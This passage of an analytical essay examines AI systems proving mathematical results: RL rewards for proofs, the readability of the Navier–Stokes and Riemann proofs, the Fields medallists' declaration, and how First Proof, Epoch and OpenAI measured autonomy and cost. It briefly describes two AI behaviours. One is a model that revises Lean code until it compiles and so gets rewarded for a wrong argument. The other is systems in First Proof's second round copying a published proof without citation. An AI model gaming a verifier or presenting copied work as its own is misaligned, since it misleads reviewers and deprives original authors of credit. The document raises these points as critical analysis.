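It is therefore hard to judge whether the techniques work outside mathematics. In the forum discussion *But since when are math proofs, or competitive programming, considered good examples*, a sceptic questioned whether proofs are hard to verify, and suggested that if OpenAI had trained its model on proofs, the method might have worked only because proofs are easy to check. A commenter in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* defended describing proofs as hard to verify, because they are substantially harder to verify than numerical answers, but left open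 whether the method would carry over to other tasks on which experts can agree within a few hours.

Wei's comments partly support the sceptic. He told Scientific American that mathematics is a good proving ground because it is "fairly objective", and that readers would disagree more about a poem. A proof grader may make mistakes, but the developer can at least find out how often by asking mathematicians to check its grades.

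### Is mathematics unusually suited to RL?

Rao's *The Curiously Playable Universe* makes a good case that formal mathematics is an "extraordinarily congenial environment for machine learning" because it has states, moves, a clear end point and, above all, a verifier. A system can try a step and learn from whether a verifier such as Lean accepts it, and it never runs out of theorems to practise on.

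Litt replied that this applies to formal mathematics, while the models of early 2026 were better at informal mathematics. If an automatic verifier were the main reason for their progress, we would expect the opposite. DeepSeekMath-V2 supports him, because it reached a gold-medal score with proofs in prose and a grader that can make mistakes. So an imperfect reward can still be useful. But this is stronger evidence against the idea that RL needs Lean than against the idea that mathematics is special, since mathematicians agree about proofs in prose far more than most people agree about an essay or a business plan.

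Later results, such as the Lean versions of the Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs, have narrowed the gap between formal and informal mathematics. Formal mathematics still seems to lag, though. The Navier–Stokes agents found their proof before Astra formalized it, and about half the manuscripts in OpenAI's October release were unverified when they came out.

If formalization becomes cheap enough, Lean could also provide the reward for proofs written in prose. This currently looks too expensive for long proofs. At LeanMarathon's cost per run, formalizing a group of 64 attempts of similar length, enough for one training update on one problem, would come to roughly $12,000 to $40,000. Wrong proofs might fail sooner and cost less, and short lemmas would be far cheaper. But a system that revises its Lean code until the code compiles may also repair a wrong proof, as Astra did with the faulty factorization,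 and training would then reward the model for an argument that doesn't work.

Even an exact check that takes little compute would reward a model only for proving the statement it was given, not for finding one worth proving. This fits Li and Litt's summary of what models did well in September 2026, which was to work through laborious calculations, combine known techniques and search enormous spaces. These are all ways to earn a reward for a correct proof.

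## Choosing questions, building concepts and explaining results

A program can produce an enormous number of correct theorems without producing one worth reading. Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman (2026) illustrate this with a deliberately silly example in *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics*. Joining every pair of k true statements with "and" gives about k² new true statements. Joining the new statements in the same way gives about k⁴, and after j rounds there are about k^(2^j). Starting from ten theorems, five rounds produce about 10^32.

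Rewarding interesting results instead is hard, because RL needs a score during training and the value of a concept may become clear only long after someone introduces it. In 1545 Gerolamo Cardano calculated with square roots of negative numbers and thought the result was useless. By 1859 Riemann needed such numbers just to state his hypothesis.

A better idea can also score worse at first. In the podcast interview *Terence Tao*, Patel points out that Copernicus's model of circular orbits around the sun predicted the planets' positions less accurately than Ptolemy's older model. Beauty isn't a safe guide either. Tao says Kepler noticed that the five Platonic solids seemed to fit into the five gaps between the six known planets. Kepler found this beautiful, but his scheme had no room for Uranus and Neptune.

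### Measuring what is interesting

Programs that look for new mathematics are much older than language models. Barkeshli and colleagues mention AM, HR and Graffiti as famous early examples. They also propose ten criteria for an agent that makes mathematical discoveries autonomously. Today's systems clearly meet some of these, such as producing proofs that others can verify. The harder criteria require the agent to propose its own theorems and definitions, select a few as its discoveries, and give reasons for its choice. The agent also has to produce a research program, which takes taste and a sense of which statements may be within reach.

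Four of the criteria suggest ways to score an agent's results, and each of them misses something:

| Measure | What it captures | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How hard the theorem is to prove from what the agent already knows | Rules out trivial variations | A hard theorem can be dull, such as the exact number of primes below some arbitrary 30-digit number |
| How much the result shortens other proofs | Finds useful lemmas and definitions | A new concept whose uses are still unknown |
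| What human experts think of it | Measures what mathematicians care about | Experts are slow, disagree, and can be wrong in the way Cardano was |
| Whether the agent keeps making discoveries when it builds on its own results | Reveals an agent that runs out of ideas | Needs another measure to decide what counts as a discovery |

The second measure is the easiest to automate. Suppose a lemma has a 50-line proof and 20 theorems need it. Without the lemma, each theorem's proof repeats those 50 lines, for a total of 1,000. With it, the proof appears once and each theorem cites it in one line, for a total of 70. But if only one theorem needs the lemma so far, stating it separately makes the text a line longer. A new definition would usually score badly when it is first introduced, so a system trained on this measure would learn to tidy up existing mathematics.

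Short can also mean unreadable. Akshay Venkatesh, a number theorist at the Institute for Advanced Study, gives a good example. A group is a set with a kind of multiplication in which every element has an inverse, and textbooks define it with a few simple rules. Using a program called OTTER, William McCune showed that a single rule is enough:

x · (y · (((z · z⁻¹) · (u · y)⁻¹) · x))⁻¹ = u

This is the best possible definition by number of axioms, but Venkatesh writes in *Human Mathematics in the Age of Reasoning Machines* that he could never use it in his course. The program's proof is about thirty lines long, and it is very hard to see how one line leads to the next.

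Mathematicians can also use a concept before they have a definition for it. Venkatesh and his co-authors worked out much of the theory of what they call hyperspherical varieties without the five axioms that now define them. They had many examples, some ways to make new ones, and a list of properties that every example should have. If a developer counted only definitions, an agent that worked this way would get no credit for its new concept until the end.

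Barkeshli and colleagues also had several frontier models rate existing discovery systems against the ten criteria. This is much quicker than asking mathematicians, but it relies on the models' taste, which is one of the things in question.

### Have models built any theory?

Theory-building means developing concepts and general results that make many problems easier, and in September Litt still listed it among the things AI systems arguably do worse than people. After the Riemann announcement, the mathematician Shing-Tung Yau said that machines are far better at solving problems than at asking them, and that the questions they ask are not very important so far, according to HK01's *黎曼猜想迎突破 丘成桐稱震動全世界* (2026). The article gives no examples, and most questions that people ask aren't important either. In a fair test, experts would rate a mix of questions from models and mathematicians without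 knowing the source of each.

The Riemann proof is the best place to look for new theory. Tao had expected it to need new mathematics or a new connection between areas, and first readings suggest that it mostly makes a connection. According to Torres, the number theorist Filippo Nuccio said the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. On a first look, Tao found that it uses much of arithmetic geometry and the Langlands program, a large body of theorems and conjectures linking number theory to highly symmetric functions. According to Root.cz, the surprise in Rubinstein's account is a link between prime numbers and elliptic curves, complex multiplication and theta functions. Mathematicians knew all of these long before 2026.

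Claude's part seems to fit this. HeadTopics reports that Claude suggested important ideas while it and Alpöge were combining existing methods into a new one. This is strong evidence that a model can help connect theories, but much weaker evidence that it can build one, especially since Alpöge chose which analogies to explore. The chain of theta lifts that replaces multiplicity comes closest to a new concept, and it will count as theory if it helps with many other problems. Axiom Math's claimed extension to a wider family of functions is an early sign that it might.

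A model might also develop concepts that suit it better than they suit people. Venkatesh compares his own solution to a problem with AlphaProof's. The problem is to find all positive whole numbers a and b for which the greatest common divisor of aⁿ + b and bⁿ + a stays the same for all large n. The only solution is a = b = 1.

Venkatesh started with the numbers' remainders on division by a prime, treating each prime separately. AlphaProof directly used the remainders on division by ab + 1. For example, if a = 2 and b = 3, then ab + 1 is 7, and the two numbers are 2ⁿ + 3 and 3ⁿ + 2. For n = 5 they are 35 and 245, both divisible by 7. For n = 6 they are 67 and 731, and neither is divisible by 7. The remainders repeat every six steps, so the greatest common divisor keeps changing.

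Working with one prime at a time suits people because division and logarithms then behave much as they do in school algebra. Venkatesh can reuse old habits and has less to remember. Division and logarithms generally don't behave that way for a number like ab + 1, which is usually not prime. AlphaProof has different limits on memory and time, so it has no particular reason to prefer primes. A number theorist can easily translate between the two solutions. But if a model built a whole theory from concepts like working with ab + 1, the theory could be very hard to translate, and people might not recognize it as a good one.

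### What readers got out of the Navier–Stokes paper

OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof as a 166-page manuscript drafted by AI. Two weeks later, most mathematicians NPR contacted believed the result but had learned very little from it. Maynard said it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the proof. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who uses AI in his own research, complained that the manuscript doesn't distinguish the important parts from the routine ones or explain how an idea is used elsewhere. He thought the proof could help the field after serious rewriting.

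Buckmaster called it "a terribly written paper". He isn't a neutral judge, because he was competing with OpenAI and accuses the company of having known more about his work than it admitted, which OpenAI denies. But he also criticized his own preliminary paper, which relied heavily on AI. He said he had rushed it out and wasn't happy with it, although the introduction contained all the key ideas.

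Gómez-Serrano's complaint fits an explanation in Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann*. Someone who spends months on a proof learns why other approaches fail and which steps matter, and this affects how she writes it up. Tao calls this knowledge the "penumbra" of a proof. The agents that solved Navier–Stokes must have tried many approaches too, but whatever they learned from the failures apparently didn't make the manuscript clearer.

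A poorly explained proof can still contain a simple idea. OpenAI's proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis took 49 pages. A few weeks later, Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said he had condensed the argument to half a page, Superinteressante reports. If that half page contains the main idea, the system had found an idea that experts could understand quickly, but had not made it clear in the proof.

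### The Riemann proof gets shorter

Three days after his announcement, Alpöge said that the 250,000 pages he had given for a written version of the Riemann proof were a joke. According to Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*, he said he couldn't produce anything readable anyway and had aimed for length instead. MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026) still presented the number as fact in December. The number doesn't show how long the argument is, and any estimate has to start from the Lean code, which Alpöge described as "full of garbage".

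Other people soon produced shorter versions:

| Version | Length | State in early December |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original Lean code by Alpöge and Claude | 17.4 million lines | Passed independent checks |
| Lean code by Luke Sernau, colleagues at Anthropic and Claude, meant to be readable | About 300,000 lines | Passed independent checks |
| Compact Lean code by the same team | About 76,000 lines | Passed independent checks |
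| Exposition by the project rh-lean-roadmap | 1,687 pages | AI-assisted, without a full human review |
| Exposition by Bartosz Naskręcki | 1,155 pages | AI-assisted, without a full human review |
| Exposition by Michael Rubinstein | 265 pages | AI-assisted and incomplete |
| Note by Olga Holtz | 6 pages | Presents the core of the argument |

The readable Lean version is about four times as long as the compact one, so making a proof as short as possible is different from making it clear. Some of the gap is there because the count for the compact version leaves out comments and blank lines. According to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis*, several of the intermediate results in Rubinstein's account still lacked a proof that people can easily follow.

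*The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, a six-page note by Holtz, who teaches at Berkeley, appeared twelve days after the announcement. It draws on the original code, Sernau's simplification and Rubinstein's account. The note is too short to prove everything the argument uses, but it can show why the argument works. Progress was faster than some experts expected. Abhishek Saha of Queen Mary University of London had told WIRED, for its article *AIが数学界屈指の難問「リーマン予想」を証明。人間はその解読に苦闘している*, that the community could probably get the proof below 10,000 pages, and perhaps below 1,000.

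Tao has suggested ordering AI-assisted results by how "digested" they are. Torres summarizes his blog post of November 20, which covers three results that came out that day:

| Result | How digested it was |
| --- | --- |
| A fluid without viscosity can break down (Euler equations) | A proof that people can read |
| A fluid with viscosity can break down without an outside force (Navier–Stokes) | A readable proof, but incomplete |
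| The generalized Riemann hypothesis | Lean code only |

This ordering has little to do with how certain the results are. The Riemann proof was less digested than the Navier–Stokes one but far more thoroughly checked. A result can also move up the list, as the Riemann proof has since done.

The delay still bothered many mathematicians. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* collects their reactions from several newspapers and magazines. Radziwiłł said that mathematics is about the question "why?" and that the Riemann proof doesn't answer it at all. Brian Conrad called it "completely outrageous" to release a proof without fully understanding it. Tao was milder and noted that there was at least a human author to consult.

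### The Fields medallists' declaration

On September 11, three days after OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 Fields Medal winners published a declaration. Tao (2026) writes in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* that the declaration grew out of a week of discussions, and that the signatories skipped a wider consultation because they thought the matter was urgent. A week after publication, the declaration had more than 7,000 signatures.

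The declaration describes solving problems as "only a tool and proxy" for the main goal of conceptual understanding and insight, according to The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field*. In the full text, which Digi24's *Cei mai mari 25 de matematicieni ai lumii avertizează asupra amenințării AI* prints in Romanian, the signatories say that the solution of a famous problem used to be a clear sign of new methods, which other mathematicians then studied and simplified over a long period. They think companies harm mathematics by treating these problems as a benchmark for their models.

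Solving a famous problem is a good reward signal for understanding as long as nobody can solve it without understanding something new. A system that searches on an enormous scale might be able to, though it isn't clear yet that any has. The quasi-Riemann proof and the Riemann proof each seem to contain a worthwhile idea. If most of the other results do too, solving famous problems will still be a sign of new ideas, but somebody will have to extract them from the proofs afterwards.

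According to Crónica's *Élite matemática mundial alerta choque entre la IA y los objetivos* (2026), the declaration's signatories also worry about results arriving faster than people can study them. They say that a large volume of claims, true or false, makes it harder to check each one, identify new methods and connect them with earlier work. If a company announces a solution before anyone can study it properly, it may also fail to credit the people whose ideas it used. But the signatories accept that AI can improve and speed up research, depending on what its developers decide to do.

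This also affects students, who learn to do research by working on problems. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* argues that mathematicians develop taste and come up with new conjectures while struggling with open ones. If models settle the open ones too quickly, new conjectures may stop appearing. That would matter most if models stayed as weak at asking questions as Yau says they are.

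### Mathematics as human understanding

Venkatesh's essay gives a deeper reason why a correct proof isn't enough. He wants to understand mathematics through the way people think about it rather than through its symbols. He recalls a remark attributed to David Hilbert that one should be able to replace "point", "line" and "plane" in geometry with "table", "chair" and "beer glass". Every proof would remain valid, but nobody would ever understand geometry in that form.

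Venkatesh finds the same human element in definitions and questions. In the early twentieth century, the American mathematician Edward Huntington pointed out that axioms determine the answer to a question but don't require anyone to ask it. They also don't explain why a particular combination of symbols deserves a name. Venkatesh concludes that writing mathematics in formal language only hides these human choices.

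Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, calls theorems and proofs the "residue" of mathematical work and says its product is human understanding. Peter Scholze, who signed the medallists' declaration, said in IMA's *AI is challenging the core values of mathematics* that mathematics can only thrive in a community of human mathematicians. He works out his own ideas without AI and generally avoids reading AI-written text.

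If human understanding is the goal by definition, no machine can reach it alone, whatever it proves. But a machine could still do the research and then explain it to people. Venkatesh thinks a formal language that tracked how hard an argument is for a person would amount to a model of part of the human mind. This suggests that a reliable reward for clear explanations would also need a good model of the reader.

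### Can machines learn to explain?

Language models may have some of that model already, since they learn from text that people wrote for each other. Baker (2026), in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, reports that he has used AI to better understand mathematical ideas that interest him. But explaining an idea that many books cover is easier than explaining a new proof. Rubinstein's account is closer to explaining a new proof, and he wrote it with help from Claude, Codex and Gemini. Because he is an expert and chose what to include, the account doesn't show how well the models would have done alone.

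A developer could measure explanations by what readers can do afterwards. One group of graduate students could read a model's explanation of a proof while another group reads an expert's, and both could then try to prove a related theorem. This would be slow and expensive, but much harder to game than asking readers whether the text seems clear.

Another reply is that a correct but ugly proof is a good starting point for a better one. Someone who simplifies a Lean proof can check after each change that it still works. Sernau and his colleagues published their shorter versions within five days. Knowing that a proof exists also lets mathematicians look for a simpler one without worrying that the theorem may be false. Yau expects mathematicians to work more like physicists and biologists, who often find a result first and understand it later.

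Timothy Nguyen, an AI researcher at Google DeepMind, predicts that the medallists' objections "will not age well". In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), he agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues that what counts as understanding changes. The classification of finite simple groups runs to thousands of pages written over several decades, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. He thinks interpreting what an AI system produces may likewise take a community of mathematicians.

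The comparison is helpful but incomplete. People wrote the parts of the classification and could explain them when they were new. Alpöge has admitted that he isn't yet an expert in parts of his own proof. This difference disappears if models can answer questions about their proofs as well as an author would.

In *AI being great at math makes human mathematicians more valuable, not less*, the economist Filipe Campante expects the shortage of understanding to make human experts more valuable, because people can't use knowledge that nobody understands. He draws on an experiment with readers of the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung*. After trying to tell real pictures from AI-generated ones, readers trusted the newspaper less but visited it more and were more likely to stay subscribed. News is very different from mathematics, and the argument works only as long as experts explain proofs better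 than models do.

On September 21, OpenAI responded to the criticism by setting up an "independent mathematics advisory group" to help review and communicate new results. One member is Martin Hairer, who had signed the declaration. OpenAI said the group won't advise it on how fast to pursue new results, although speed was one of the signatories' main complaints. Two weeks later, OpenAI released its 722 manuscripts. If an expert needed a week to read each one properly, reading them all would take about 14 years.

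## Judging how much an AI system did on its own

A finished proof looks the same whether an AI system wrote it alone on the first try or an expert gave the system hints for a month and threw away fifty bad versions. Lean can be used to check that the proof is correct, but not to find out how it was produced. Readers need that history to judge the system's autonomy, and they usually depend on the people who ran the system to provide it.

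Six questions cover most of it:

| Question | Why the answer matters |
| --- | --- |
| Who chose the problem? | Someone who knows what models are good at can pick problems that suit them |
| Who supplied ideas? | One sentence from an expert can replace hours of searching |
| How many problems did the system try? | Ten solutions mean much less after 4,000 tries than after 20 |
| How many outputs did somebody discard, and who? | An expert who picks the right proof from a pile has done part of the work |
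| What did it cost? | The successful attempts may be a tiny part of the bill |
| Was the answer already in print? | The system may have looked it up or adapted a closely related proof |

In July 2026, Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* described the best AI results as an "existence proof". These results show that AI can make highly significant contributions to research, but we can't tell how often it does without knowing how many problems were tried.

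The question about discarded outputs is easy to overlook. Suppose a system proves a certain theorem correctly one time in three. If it makes three independent attempts and an expert picks out a correct proof whenever there is one, the announced proof will be correct about 70% of the time. If the system picks one at random instead, the rate falls to about 33%. The system deserves credit for the 70% only if it can recognize its own correct proof without the expert.

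Problems that people and AI solve together are hard to score, and the scoring rules are still changing. Epoch AI revised how it counts such problems on September 16, according to *Open Problems*, the page for its benchmark of unsolved problems.

### The first round of First Proof

In February 2026, a group of research mathematicians published a test called First Proof, made up of ten statements that had come up in their own work. They had proved all ten, in at most five pages each, but hadn't published the proofs or posted them online. Anyone could try the problems with AI for a week before the group released its solutions, as Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues explain in *First Proof Second Batch* (2026). The test deals well with two of the six questions, because no AI company chose the problems and models couldn't look up the proofs.

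The rules prohibited mathematical input or prodding from people, but the organizers could not enforce this. Participants ran their own systems and reported what they had done.

OpenAI tried all ten problems with a model that it was still training. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes the human supervision as limited, but it also lists several ways in which people took part:

| What people did | What they may have contributed |
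| --- | --- |
| Suggested that the model retry strategies that had looked fruitful earlier | A judgment about which route to take |
| Asked it to expand or clarify parts of a proof after experts had commented | A hint about where the proof was weak |
| Passed text between the model and ChatGPT for verification, formatting and style | Another round of error-checking |
| Presented the best of a few attempts on some problems | A decision about which proof was good |

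None of this requires a person to supply a new mathematical idea. But much of the difficulty in planning a proof is choosing between strategies, so suggesting that the model return to an earlier strategy can help it a lot, even if the model came up with that strategy. OpenAI conceded that the process was less clean than a properly controlled evaluation.

The model also changed during the test. James R. Lee, an OpenAI researcher, said that it could solve problems 9 and 10 at the start. As training continued, it solved at least three more by OpenAI's own estimate, including problem 6 and, two days later, problem 4. Retraining gives the company a new system to try on every problem the old one failed, though it isn't the same as giving a hint. OpenAI didn't say how many attempts it made in total.

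OpenAI posted its proofs on February 14 and at first believed its answer to problem 2 was probably correct. After reading the organizers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis, it decided the answer was wrong. By February 20, it claimed that at least five of the ten proofs had a high chance of being correct, and experts were still reviewing several others. So even OpenAI's own researchers, who were training the model to be more rigorous, needed outsiders to tell them which proofs were correct.

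Litt estimated that AI had solved six to eight of the ten problems, which is impressive because their proofs had never appeared in public. But his estimate includes all correct proofs, whether or not a model found them alone. The organizers didn't formally grade the proofs or verify anyone's account of how they were made. According to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, the organizers found some solutions nearly impossible to check and couldn't always tell how much mathematicians had guided the AI.

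### The organizers run the second round themselves

For the second round, in May and June, the organizers ran the systems on their own rented machines. Each system received ten new problems and had 24 hours to return its solutions without further interaction. It also had to log its inputs, outputs and reasoning, and the organizers published these logs. Thirty experts refereed the solutions without knowing which system had written which, and each solution received at least two reports. Abouzaid and colleagues call the autonomy of the systems in this round "near-guaranteed", compared with "not verified" in February.

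The controlled run tested ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three scaffolds built by academic teams. At least one system got a passing grade on seven of the ten problems, meaning that referees found the proof essentially flawless or in need of only minor revisions. But that score combines all four systems' results, after referees had picked out the good solutions. The best single system solved six problems according to *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026), or "six or seven" according to Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*. RMA's score of eight on the second batch was not part of this run.

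The organizers' choice of problems also makes the systems look worse. Before the test, the mathematicians who wrote the problems gave each one to several strong models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, with a limit of 30 minutes. None of those models solved any of the ten problems in the final test, and the organizers dropped two candidates at this stage because the answer followed quickly from existing papers. A score of six out of ten therefore covers only problems that similar models had failed to solve under a tighter time limit. The systems would probably solve a larger share of all the results mathematicians prove in a month.

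Problem 2 shows that part of an answer may already be published. It was analogous to a problem that its author, Richard Schwartz of Brown University, had already solved and published. Three systems solved the new problem, all by translating his earlier proof to the new setting. Several solutions copied his wording line by line and reused his labels B, T, D and H, without citing his paper. Abouzaid and colleagues write that a human who submitted this would have been flagged for plagiarism. But one system solved problem 5, about random processes in space and time, by a new approach that impressed the referees and differed from the authors' proof.

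Harvard FAS reports that the organizers turned down offers to test companies' most advanced internal models. They wanted to test only systems that were in principle open to the public, so that others could repeat the experiment. This makes their results unusually trustworthy, but it also means the best evidence about autonomy comes from systems weaker than those behind the most famous proofs. For the strongest systems, outsiders mostly have to rely on the companies' own accounts.

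### Runs that also count the failures

In May 2026, Google DeepMind reported on agents that search for formal proofs. According to the paper's abstract, which the website Backlist reproduces in part, the best agent autonomously resolved 9 of 353 open problems posed by Erdős, for a few hundred dollars per problem. It also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from the OEIS, an online encyclopedia of number sequences.

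Epoch AI published its own test, FrontierMath Erdős, in September. Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős problems website, chose 68 conjectures that he considered both difficult and important, out of the 652 problems still open there. Each model got one attempt per conjecture and had to prove or disprove it in Lean within 72 hours and $300 of computing, as Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, and Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describe. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two. GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 solved none. Epoch also gave Astra further attempts with larger budgets:

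| Run | Solved | Computing cost | Human help |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepMind, Erdős problems | 9 of 353 (2.5%) | A few hundred dollars per problem | None, by the developers' account |
| DeepMind, OEIS conjectures | 44 of 492 (8.9%) | Not stated in the abstract | None mentioned in the abstract |
| Epoch, official run with Astra | 2 of 68 (2.9%) | About $20,000 in total | None during the attempts |
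| Epoch, all attempts with Astra | 5 of 68 (7.4%) | Over $220,000 in total | People chose which problems to retry, the budgets and the agent setup |

The two successful attempts in Epoch's official run cost $218 and $247. But Epoch paid for all 68 attempts, so the run cost about $10,000 per solution. DeepMind's agent tried about 39 Erdős problems for each one it resolved. If each problem cost $300, that comes to about $12,000 per solution.

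The difference is even larger for Epoch's additional attempts. Astra solved five problems at least once, and the cheapest successful attempts cost $47, $154, $363, $405 and $617. Someone who reported only these could truthfully say that an AI had solved five important open problems for less than $1,600, even though the total cost was about 140 times as high.

Readers could easily make this kind of mistake with OpenAI's figure of roughly $2,000 for its ten August results. Willison (2026) took it as the cost of each solution, which would make the total ten times as high, but even that difference could be small compared with the undisclosed cost of the failed attempts.

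Epoch's repeated attempts also help show how much luck was involved. Astra solved problem 74 in all six attempts and problem 126 in all four, so these two successes are unlikely to be luck. It solved each of the other three problems only once or twice in three or four attempts, and every one of those solutions cost more than $300. The official score of two is therefore fair for that budget, but it doesn't show that the other 66 conjectures were all beyond the model.

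Requiring a Lean proof makes the test harder in another way. OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture took 18 pages in prose but 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep result that the disproof relied on. A model that found such an argument within Epoch's budget would almost certainly run out of money before formalizing it, and would score zero.

DeepMind's 2.5% and Epoch's 2.9% can't be compared directly. Bloom chose his conjectures for their difficulty, and he estimated that AI had previously solved only three to five Erdős problems that difficult. DeepMind's list was five times as long and must have included many easier problems, since only 652 were open on Bloom's site even in August.

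Even a published denominator can count the same problem more than once. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), its 68 conjectures cover only 65 problems. One problem is to find the fewest colors needed to color the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same color. Epoch lists a separate conjecture for each of the three possible answers. Proving one would disprove the other two, so a model that solved this problem could get three points.

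By October 29, someone had solved 17 of the 68 problems, many of them in OpenAI's October release. That is a quarter of the list in about two months, so the 3% from September is already a poor guide to what AI can do with a larger budget or a newer model. But the 17 include solutions by anyone, with or without AI, after an unknown number of attempts. They show which problems people and AI can solve, whereas Epoch's own run measures how often one particular system solves a problem.

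### When the answer is already in print

All these success rates are valid only if the problems were really open. In October 2025, OpenAI's Kevin Weil credited GPT-5 with solving ten Erdős problems, but it had found the solutions in published papers.

The word "found" was ambiguous. GPT-5 had located existing solutions, but readers understood that it had discovered new ones. Weil added to the confusion by calling the problems previously unsolved and claiming progress on eleven more. According to The Decoder, Sébastien Bubeck, another OpenAI researcher, used the same phrase even though he knew what GPT-5 had actually contributed. The researchers later admitted the mistake and deleted most of the posts.

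This confusion is hard to avoid because a model often can't identify the source of an idea. A model with internet access may retrieve the paper and cite it, which lets the reader see the source. But it can also reproduce an argument from its training text without any sign that the argument came from there. In Aletheia's audit, too, most of the correct answers were already in the literature.

As a precaution, Epoch gave the models no internet access, only a stored collection of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. It also plans to remove problems from the comparison once their solutions could be in a new model's training text. An overlooked solution is much less likely for Bloom's 68 conjectures than for obscure ones, since many mathematicians would have wanted to know about it.

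A problem can also be open because nobody has tried very hard to solve it. Solving such a problem is still a legitimate discovery for a machine, but it is weaker evidence of ability than "open for decades" suggests. Epoch points out that many Erdős problems never attracted much attention and turned out to be easy for people as well as for AI.

### What OpenAI disclosed about its October release

On September 21, OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* claimed that a model in training since August 28 had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems. It didn't name the problems, so for two weeks nobody outside OpenAI could apply even the simplest of the six questions. The October 6 release, which included 722 manuscripts in 372 families, answered some of those questions.

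OpenAI's unreleased model produced about nine families of results for every hundred of its roughly 4,000 problems, but this isn't quite a success rate. A family can contain a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI published only results it considered significant enough, so the model may have solved more problems than the published results suggest. Nobody outside the company knows how hard the problems were.

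Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland of MIT wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems that the model failed to solve. With that list, mathematicians could work out success rates by field.

If the failed problems also averaged about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, the whole evaluation used about 12,000 hours, or 32 hours for each published family. The failures may well have taken longer, because a model can stop once it finds a proof. OpenAI gave an average but not the computing time for each problem, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*.

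**Human ideas.** The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports, citing Scientific American, that nearly all the results came from one agent answering one prompt. If that is right, nobody redirected the model while it worked. But OpenAI hasn't published the prompts, and a single prompt can contain a hint. In Litt's experiment with GPT-5 Pro, one sentence helped the model more than hours of contentless prompting. Sutherland told Scientific American that people should treat the single-prompt claim as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can replicate the results.

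Two of the best-known results are exceptions to OpenAI's standard procedure: the zero-free region for the Riemann zeta function, also called the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, and a proof of the Hodge conjecture for a special class of geometric objects (CM abelian varieties). People also edited the zeta proof to make it more readable. So the claim that one prompt was enough applies mostly to the less famous results, which got less news coverage.

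**The choice of problems.** Several mathematicians suggested to Scientific American that the model had posed some of the questions itself. They doubted anyone at OpenAI would have thought of these questions. A few were very specific, and others went against what experts believed. OpenAI didn't respond when the magazine asked about this.

If they are right, OpenAI's system is more autonomous than OpenAI has disclosed, since models are supposedly bad at asking good questions. The 4,000 would also be harder to interpret, because a system that writes its own problems can produce many that are easy for it, and solving those would be little evidence that it could solve a problem a mathematician brings to it. OpenAI could clear this up by labeling each problem with its source.

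OpenAI's repository had Lean proofs for about 42% of the main results, according to Infobae's report of late November. For the rest, readers had to do much of the work of sorting good results from bad. Kevin Buzzard looked at thirty manuscripts in or near his area of number theory and found only seven of them relevant and only one formally verified, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). He looked soon after the release, and OpenAI has promised to keep adding Lean proofs, so the share that is formally verified may now be higher than his sample suggests.

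The reports disagree about who found the sign error that led OpenAI to withdraw three manuscripts the next day. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits an internal audit by the company, and Infobae's November report credits outside experts. This matters for autonomy because a company that can find its own model's mistakes needs less help than one that relies on volunteers. The error was in one manuscript, and the other two were withdrawn because they used a construction from it.

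Infobae still reported three withdrawals on November 29, which would leave 719 of the 722 manuscripts. So few were withdrawn mainly because people had checked few of them. Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, and some proofs to contain errors that may be serious.

### What the advisory group asked for

OpenAI consulted the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) before the release. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that OpenAI formed this group. But according to AGMAI, OpenAI approached some of the members about an external advisory board, and they decided, with its agreement, to set up an independent group instead. Its nine members take no payment for the work, and AGMAI states that it has no power over any company's decisions.

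The group collected more than 600 replies from mathematicians before it published its recommendations on September 29. It urged companies to release results promptly and to disclose the model, the prompts and the computing used. OpenAI supplied the number of problems, the average amount of computing used, and shortened accounts of the model's reasoning for ten of the 372 families. It withheld the prompts and the model's name.

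AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) opens by asking companies to stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models that other scientists can't use. OpenAI plans to continue doing so. The Association for Human Mathematics, a group critical of AI companies, accused OpenAI of claiming legitimacy from the advice while ignoring its central premise (full statement in AHM 2026). The association's objection is mainly about scientific norms, but if other researchers could run the model, they could also give it the same problems and see whether it solves them without help.

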